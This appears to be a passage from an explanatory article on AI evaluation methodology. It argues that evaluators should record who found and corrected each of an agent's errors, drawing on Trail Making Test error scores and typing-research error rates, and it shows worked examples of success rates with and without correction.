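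To compare models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend either giving every model the same scaffold or testing every model with several scaffolds. Using one scaffold requires less testing and makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking holds only for that scaffold, which may suit one model better than another. Using several shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold. If model B scores higher unaided and model A scores higher with a corrector, neither is more capable overall, so the comparison has to specify the conditions.

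When evaluators want to know how much harm someone could do with a model, it is especially important to know the most that a skilled user could achieve. Harding and Sharadin give the example of inexperienced programmers, who might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it alone. A low unaided score therefore can't rule out misuse, and evaluators should provide generous help, including retries, good tools and expert guidance. Even then, their best result is only a minimum, because a more skilled user or a better scaffold could achieve more.

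## What to record when errors are corrected

Some neuropsychologists record errors on the Trail Making Test as well as the completion time. AI evaluators can do the same with an *error record*, a log of each error's type, who found it, who corrected it, and how much extra time or work it caused.

### Error scores beside the time

Edith Kaplan wanted examiners to record how people go about a test. She helped develop the Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System (D-KEFS), a set of tests of planning, switching and self-control published in 2001. It includes a version of the Trail Making Test with a part in which people alternate between numbers and letters, as in Part B.

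The D-KEFS version has an error score as well as a completion time. *Prenatal Exposure to Chemical Mixtures and Cognitive Flexibility among Adolescents*, a study in which 15-year-olds took the test, lists three kinds of error that make up the score. *Set-loss errors* include failures to alternate, *sequencing errors* are much the same as in Kopp and colleagues' study, and *time-discontinue errors* occur when the time limit ends the test early.

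A newer tablet edition counts errors automatically. The person touches the circles in order, and the software draws the lines (Delis and Kaplan, 2025, *Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System Advanced*). The main score is the average time per connection.

Pearson's sample *Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System Advanced Score Report* (2025) gives results for a 21-year-old man. On the task with numbers and letters, he made 24 correct connections and one sequencing error. He averaged 3.6 seconds per correct connection, including time lost to errors, and 3.5 seconds per response, right or wrong. Like Anna in the earlier example, he was slow but accurate. Across all three switching tasks, his response speed was at the 16th percentile for his age and his error score was at the 63rd.

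The meaning of the errors is less clear. *Interpreting executive and lower-order error scores on the timed subtests* (2020) examined the D-KEFS results of 427 adults. Errors on the simpler control tasks were related to speed on the harder tests, such as those that require switching, at every age. Errors on the harder tests themselves were related to that speed only among older people. A clinician therefore needs to know how many errors there were and which task each one came from.

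### People who run out of time

Someone with two circles left after 300 seconds on Part B gets the same score as someone who has connected only three. In *Lowering the Floor on Trail Making Test Part B*, Correia, Ahern and colleagues (2015) proposed an efficiency score that distinguishes between them. It combines time, the number of correct moves, errors of commission (wrong connections) and errors of omission (missing connections).

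Carrard, Eyer and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Adapted Home-Based Exercises in Dementia* with 12 people who had early Alzheimer's disease. In the calculation, they also list the moves a person never attempted because the test ended early. An examiner who records these moves separately can distinguish a person who skipped circle L from one who never reached it.

Smith Watts, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *Trail-Making Test Part B*, compared the efficiency score with a prorated score in 30 veterans who had failed to finish Part B on at least one of two visits, which were about 20 months apart on average. The two scores were highly correlated, but only the efficiency score showed a significant decline between visits. The efficiency score also seemed to produce fewer extreme values.

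Simple proration can produce extreme values. If a person has made 22 of the 24 connections after 300 seconds, multiplying 300 by 24/22 gives an estimated completion time of 327 seconds. For a person who has made three, the estimate is 2,400 seconds, which could greatly raise the average of a small group.

Another solution is to use a measure that doesn't require everyone to finish. The tablet D-KEFS uses the average time per connection, which let Delis and Kaplan cut the time limit for the number-letter task from 240 seconds in the original D-KEFS to 150. They argue that the last couple of minutes frustrate people who are struggling and rarely add useful information. *Unveiling Trail Making Test*, a study of hand and eye movements, allowed only 25 seconds per trial. It reported the time people took to connect 12 circles and, separately, the percentage of trials in which they got that far.

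Examiners can also limit the amount of correction. The form for Look AHEAD, a US trial of weight loss in people with type 2 diabetes, instructs examiners to log errors and stop the test after five redirections or 300 seconds. This limit would almost certainly stop the person in the earlier example who got only half the steps right, since they would have less than one chance in 3,000 of finishing with five errors or fewer.

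### Corrected and uncorrected errors

Researchers who study typing face a similar problem, because an error that the typist deletes leaves no trace in the finished text. Some experimenters made people type each letter correctly before going on, much as a Trail Making examiner does. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2003), in *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, considered this unnatural. They let people correct errors as they normally would, recorded every keystroke, and calculated three rates:

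corrected error rate = IF / (C + INF + IF)

uncorrected error rate = INF / (C + INF + IF)

total error rate = (IF + INF) / (C + INF + IF)

C is the number of correct characters, IF is the number of errors the typist fixed, and INF is the number left in the text, including missing letters. In one example, a person types 14 correct characters, leaves out an "e", adds a "p" that stays in the text, and types an "x" but deletes it. The corrected error rate is 1/17, or 5.9 percent, the uncorrected error rate is 2/17, or 11.8 percent, and the total error rate is 17.6 percent.

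Soukoreff and MacKenzie tried the method with 12 volunteers, who typed short phrases with their thumbs on a miniature keyboard. The table shows two of them.

| | Errors left in the text | Errors corrected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 2 | 0.12% | 18.43% | 18.56% |
| Participant 11 | 2.73% | 0.75% | 3.48% |

Participant 2 left far fewer errors in the finished text than the other participant, but made more than five times as many while typing and fixed almost all of them. Someone who saw only the finished text would have wrongly ranked Participant 2 as the more accurate typist.

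In these trials, the phrase stayed on the screen while people typed. In others, it disappeared at the first keystroke, which made errors harder to spot. When the phrase disappeared, the average share of errors left in the text rose from 0.79 to 2.36 percent, but the total error rate did not change significantly. Seeing the phrase helped people find their errors but did not clearly help them avoid making errors. People also typed more slowly when they could see it, at 25.3 words per minute instead of 27.1, probably because they spent time checking.

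Soukoreff and MacKenzie also explain why a single measure of effort is not enough. Keystrokes per character, an older measure, is high both when a typist makes many errors that are easy to fix and when they make a few that take a lot of work. Completion time has the same weakness.

### A minimum record for an AI evaluation

The typists found their own errors, but an AI evaluation may have several correctors. Its record therefore also has to show who found each error and what they told the model. The table gives a minimum record for three invented tasks in which an agent prepares a sales report.

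| What to record | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Type of error | None | Dates in the wrong format | Refunds counted as sales |
| Who found it | – | Test suite | Person |
| What the corrector told the model | Nothing | "Date test failed" | Which total was wrong, and why |
| Who repaired it | – | Model | Nobody |
| Time and cost added | None | 3 min, $0.20 | 25 min, including 10 of the person's, and $1.10 |
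| How the run ended | Finished | Finished | Stopped at the two-hour limit with 6 of 8 sections done |

In Task B, the model still had to find the faulty dates, while in Task C the person had already explained the error. The person's time needs its own entry because ten minutes of an expert's time may cost much more than the computing.

Evaluation reports already have a place for some of the surrounding information. The framework by Carro and colleagues covers whether the user and the system exchanged one message or several, and who or what judged the output. If the judge is an AI model, it should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models may favour work like their own. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose the scaffold. These details describe the evaluation as a whole, and the error record adds what happened on each task.

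The entries would be most useful if different evaluators recorded the same ones. In *Analysis of Text Entry Performance Metrics*, Arif and Stuerzlinger collected results from well-designed typing experiments, but the reported figures varied so widely that it was difficult to work out meaningful average speeds and error rates.

### One run, three success rates

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and finishes 52 without correction. An automatic check flags an error in each of the other 48, and the agent then finishes 23 of them. A person names the error in each of the remaining 25, and the agent finishes 15 of those but not the other ten. Independent tests confirm that all 90 finished tasks are right.

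| Correction allowed | Tasks added | Success rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 52% | The model with its minimal scaffold |
| Automatic check | 23 | 75% | The model with the check |
| Automatic check and a person | 15 | 90% | The model with the check and that person |

Each rate is the best guide for users whose model will be corrected in the same way. For the 90 percent rate, this includes correction by a person with similar knowledge.

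The person's help took more time than the 15 extra successes suggest. If the person spent ten minutes on each of the 25 tasks, the total is 250 minutes, or about 17 minutes per extra success, because the help on the ten unfinished tasks took time too. Another model might also reach 90 percent by finishing 80 tasks on the first attempt, six after the check and four after the person's help. The person would then help with only 14 tasks, which would take 140 minutes.

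Some of the 23 tasks that succeeded after the model saw the check's message might have succeeded on any second attempt, as in pass@k. To estimate how many, the evaluators could have the model start all 48 tasks again without showing it the message. If 14 succeeded that way, the message would account for roughly nine of the 23.

How the evaluators treat unfinished tasks can change every figure. If they leave out the last ten, the three rates become 58, 83 and 100 percent. Evaluators can have good reasons to exclude a run, such as a fault in the evaluation software, but an agent that runs out of time has failed under the rules.

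Average times have the same problem. Suppose the 90 finished tasks took 40 minutes on average, and the other ten stopped at a two-hour limit. Counting each unfinished task as two hours, much as an unfinished Part B counts as 300 seconds, raises the average to 48 minutes. With a four-hour limit, it would be 60 minutes even if the agent finished no more tasks. Evaluators should therefore report the limit, the number of tasks that reached it, and how far the agent had got in each.

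### When a run without correction is still necessary

The 52 percent may overstate or understate the model's unaided score, even though nobody corrected those tasks. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a person's advice on task 10 could prevent an error on task 30, which would make the figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because the check may have flagged some errors before the model could detect them itself.

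Corrections within a long task are even harder to adjust for. Suppose a person corrects a wrong assumption at step 3 of a 20-step task, and the model does all the other steps correctly. The record shows 19 correct steps out of 20, which suggests an accuracy of 95 percent. But the last 17 steps depended on the corrected assumption. Without the correction, all 17 might have been wrong, or the model might have noticed the problem at step 5 and gone back. A reader can't tell from the record which would have happened.

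Evaluators can find out how well the agent does without correction only by running the tasks again with no corrector and with the agent's memory cleared. One rerun of 100 tasks gives a rough answer, since an agent that succeeds 52 percent of the time could easily score from 42 to 62 percent. Several reruns would narrow that range. If full reruns cost too much, evaluators can rerun a random sample of the tasks. The sample should include tasks that the agent finished without correction, because corrections on earlier tasks may have helped it finish those too.

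### The cost of logging and the definition of an error

Keeping an error record takes time, particularly by hand. Diaz-Orueta and colleagues note that examiners score clock drawings, another common test, in different ways and can miss subtle signs of decline. Recording the drawing digitally reduces this work. They describe a study of 106 people in which a digital version measured drawing time and pausing time separately. Younger people with depression paused for a larger share of the time than older people with depression, although the two groups performed similarly overall.

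Automatic logging should be even easier in AI evaluations. The scaffold already passes the check's messages to the model, so it can save each message with its time and cost. A person's help takes more effort to record unless it goes through the same software. Sorting errors into types takes the most judgement, but evaluators can sort only a random sample and log the other entries for every task.

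A more fundamental objection is that people disagree about what counts as an error. *Examining the Acute Effects of Classroom-Based Physical Activity Breaks on Executive Functioning*, a study of children aged 11 to 14, counted lifting the pencil as an error in the Trail Making Test and added the number of errors to the completion time in seconds. By that formula, Ben's four errors would raise his score from 80 to 84, although his 80 seconds already include the time he spent correcting them. If each error added five points instead of one, he would score 100, and nothing about the test shows which penalty is right.

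The study of 15-year-olds combined time and errors differently. It put those who finished in under 67 seconds with no errors in the best group and everyone else in the poor group. A teenager who finished in 40 seconds with one error would be in the same group as one who took three minutes and made six errors. Evaluators can avoid such arbitrary choices by reporting time and errors separately.

Even a simple error count depends on the counting rule. Soukoreff and MacKenzie describe a typed phrase that seems to contain six errors when a program compares it with the original letter by letter. The typist had probably made only two, an extra "x" and a missing "o", which put the letters between them out of place. Soukoreff and MacKenzie therefore count the smallest number of changes that would turn one text into the other. The same problem arises when an AI model carries one wrong number through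 50 later steps. Evaluators could count the original error once and mark the later ones as its consequences, as long as they state the rule.

The 52, 75 and 90 percent in the example depend only on who or what stepped in before each task was finished, which is usually easier to establish than the number of errors. Some cases are still borderline. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run and reports mistakes it finds, reacts to the model's errors, so it is a corrector by the standard in the previous section. But an evaluator might reasonably treat it as one of the model's ordinary tools. That choice could move many tasks in a programming evaluation from the first row of the table to the second, so evaluators need to say which kinds of feedback they counted as correction.
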